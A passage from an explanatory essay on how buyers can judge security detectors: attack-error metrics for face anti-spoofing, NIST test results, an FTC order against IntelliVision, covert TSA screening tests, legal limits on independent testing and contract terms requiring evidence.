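- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that it wrongly treats as attacks.

A buyer needs both figures at the same setting. A system that rejected everybody would have a perfect APCER and be useless.

The buyer also needs the APCER for each type of attack, as an example in the standard shows. Suppose testers try ten types of attack, 100 times each. System A stops every attack of nine types but none of the tenth, so it stops 90% overall, and its APCER for the tenth type is 100%. System B stops 85% of each type, so its APCER is 15% for every type. System A has the better average, but anyone who learns about the tenth type can beat it every time. It is the better choice only if the operator can prevent that type of attack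 in some other way.

A good result applies only to the types of attack that the testers tried. For an ordinary accuracy test, they can recruit people who resemble the system's future users, but they cannot choose a representative sample of attacks because nobody has a complete list. ISO/IEC estimate that known materials alone could produce tens of thousands of types of fake fingerprint. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and the results would not apply to new materials.

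Even when testers include a type of attack, their sample may be small. If 100 attacks in a row fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. The standard also leaves out attacks that bypass the sensor, according to the ISO/IEC summary. A website could therefore have excellent test results for photographs held up to a camera but no evidence about fake video fed directly into its software.

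NIST tested how well 82 programs from 45 developers detect attacks on face recognition. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) found that several developers could reliably detect printed or replayed photographs and flexible silicone masks. Some other types of attack produced high error rates in every program, although public sources had described all of them and developers could have prepared. The test covered only software that analyses ordinary pictures and video, so systems with depth or infrared sensors might do better. NIST's tests on merged passport photographs found a similar weakness with unfamiliar blending methods.

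### A regulator asks for proof

IntelliVision, a California company, sold face recognition software for home security systems. It claimed that its anti-spoofing technology stopped photographs and videos from tricking the system. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this claim, or for its claim that the software had no racial or gender bias. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision had trained the software on pictures of about 100,000 people, not the millions of faces it advertised.

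The final order, which the FTC approved unanimously in January 2025, bars IntelliVision from making any claim about how well it detects spoofing unless it has "competent and reliable testing" to support the claim. Each violation can cost up to $51,744. For a buyer worried about attacks, this order is more useful than Evolv's, which does not mention evasion.

Like Evolv, IntelliVision can comply by making more modest claims. The order requires it to test its protection against spoofing only if it advertises that protection, and other vendors are bound only by the general ban on deceptive advertising, so buyers who want evidence still have to ask for it.

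### Covert tests at American airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers at US airports, and its own staff and government watchdogs have long tested it covertly. In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. ABC News cited officials briefed on a secret report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department.

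Seventy attempts are enough to show a serious problem. If they were a fair sample, the true failure rate under the same conditions was probably between 88% and 99%. But the testers were looking for weaknesses and probably knew more about airport security than most smugglers, so the result does not show that screeners miss 96% of all weapons.

TSA also finds thousands of guns a year (6,678 in 2024), and most of their owners say they forgot they were carrying them. Screeners who are good at finding forgotten guns can still be bad at finding deliberately hidden ones. TSA's count of seized guns would not show how many were missed, just as the alert records in Dorchester County's schools could not show how many weapons Evolv's scanners had missed.

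Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson reassigned TSA's acting head on the day the story appeared. He also ordered new training for screeners, retesting of the equipment and more covert testing. In 2017 ABC News reported that screeners had failed about 80% of a new round of tests. That suggests some improvement, though the two rounds may not have been equally difficult.

TSA was slow to fix vulnerabilities that its covert testers found. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the testers had submitted nine vulnerabilities since 2015 to a process set up to fix them. By September 2018, TSA had not formally resolved any of them, and in some cases it had taken up to seven months to decide which office was responsible.

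No overall failure rate seems to have become public since 2017, so outsiders cannot tell whether screening has improved.

### Who else may test a detector

Few schools or police forces have a testing team like TSA's, and outside researchers face legal problems that vary by detector. Carrying a knife into a school to test a scanner is generally a crime. A researcher who tests a patterned plate cover on a Florida road could be jailed. Testing software that finds abuse images may require images that are illegal to possess. In most places anyone can legally wear a patterned shirt past a camera, but only the operator can see whether the software missed them.

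Lawmakers can make exceptions for testers. When the European Parliament and Council banned AI systems for generating child abuse images in 2026, they noted that the ban should not prevent legitimate testing of whether a system complies.

Hacking laws are a greater concern for researchers who take a camera apart or copy its software. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people under the federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. A copyright exemption, renewed in 2024, lets researchers get around software locks on devices they have lawfully acquired, such as a camera bought in a shop, but it does not help with a camera the police have mounted on a pole.

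Contracts can also prevent testing, as Flock's reportedly does by banning reverse-engineering. Some software companies forbid customers to publish test results, a restriction known as a DeWitt clause after a professor whose database tests annoyed Oracle in the 1980s. Such clauses are not always enforceable. In 2003 a New York court stopped the security software company Network Associates from telling customers they could not publish reviews without its consent, because the court found the wording deceptive. Public bodies may also have to release results whatever their contracts say, as happened when IPVM obtained the full report on Evolv's stadium test.

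Amazon has taken a better approach with its cloud services, which include face recognition. Its terms have let customers publish test results if they include enough information for others to repeat the test. In return, Amazon may test the customer's products and publish the results. A vendor of weapons scanners might reasonably object to customers publishing full instructions for a test, but it could accept the same arrangement if they shared the details only with other buyers.

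### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Disclosure programmes offer researchers a safer way to report weaknesses. The vendor says where to send reports, promises not to sue people who follow the rules, and usually gets some time to fix the problem before publication. Since 2020, US civilian federal agencies have had to publish disclosure policies for their internet-connected systems. But many programmes were written with software bugs in mind and may not cover a printed pattern that fools a camera.

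A fixed deadline also suits software bugs better than evasion. A company can often correct a faulty line of code in weeks. Retraining a detector takes longer and may not work, and replacing the hashes in a database of abuse images may be impossible. This is the best argument for keeping some attacks secret, because publication could help offenders for years before it helped defenders. In the ten-type example, publishing the attack that always beats System A would make System A useless wherever that attack was possible.

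But the same example shows why buyers need to know that System A has such a weakness. Offenders can experiment without publishing their results, and a school that knows only the 90% average might stop checking bags. In its face test, NIST reports error rates for each numbered type of attack but describes only the types it has chosen to disclose. As a reasonable compromise, vendors could do the same and give the missing details to buyers who agree to keep them confidential.

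### What a purchase contract could require

Contracts sometimes protect the vendor much better than the buyer. The FTC banned the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance, because it had failed to prevent harm to customers. According to the FTC's 2023 complaint, one of Rite Aid's suppliers had disclaimed any warranty that its face recognition was accurate. A clause like that is a reason for a buyer to ask for test results before signing.

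The EU's model clauses for public bodies buying high-risk AI, updated in 2025, require the supplier to provide an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity. They leave the details to an annex, and "appropriate" is hard to enforce unless the annex gives numbers. They also give the buyer a right to audit. Buyers could use similar clauses for plate readers and weapons scanners, even though the AI Act does not treat these as high-risk.

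Those numbers could follow NIST's 2017 digital identity guidelines, since replaced, which recommended that biometric systems stop at least 90% of presentation attacks of each relevant type. System A would have missed this target despite its 90% average, because it missed every attack of one type. To show with 95% confidence that a detector meets the target for one type, testers would need it to stop 29 attacks in a row. Ten types would take 290 attempts, which a school district or police force could probably arrange in a few days. The contract should also limit false alarms at the same setting, so that the vendor cannot pass by making the detector too sensitive for daily use.

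The buyer should choose the attacks, or have an independent tester do so, and keep some of them secret from the vendor until the test. Testing should start with simple methods, because people use them most. The contract should require another test after each major software update, because an update can introduce new weaknesses. It should also let the buyer share the error rates with other agencies and the public without publishing instructions for the attacks.

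Finally, the contract should specify what happens if the detector fails. Before signing, a school could negotiate a right to cancel like the one some of Evolv's customers gained only after a federal investigation. It could also negotiate a partial refund if the scanner does worse in the school's tests than the vendor promised.
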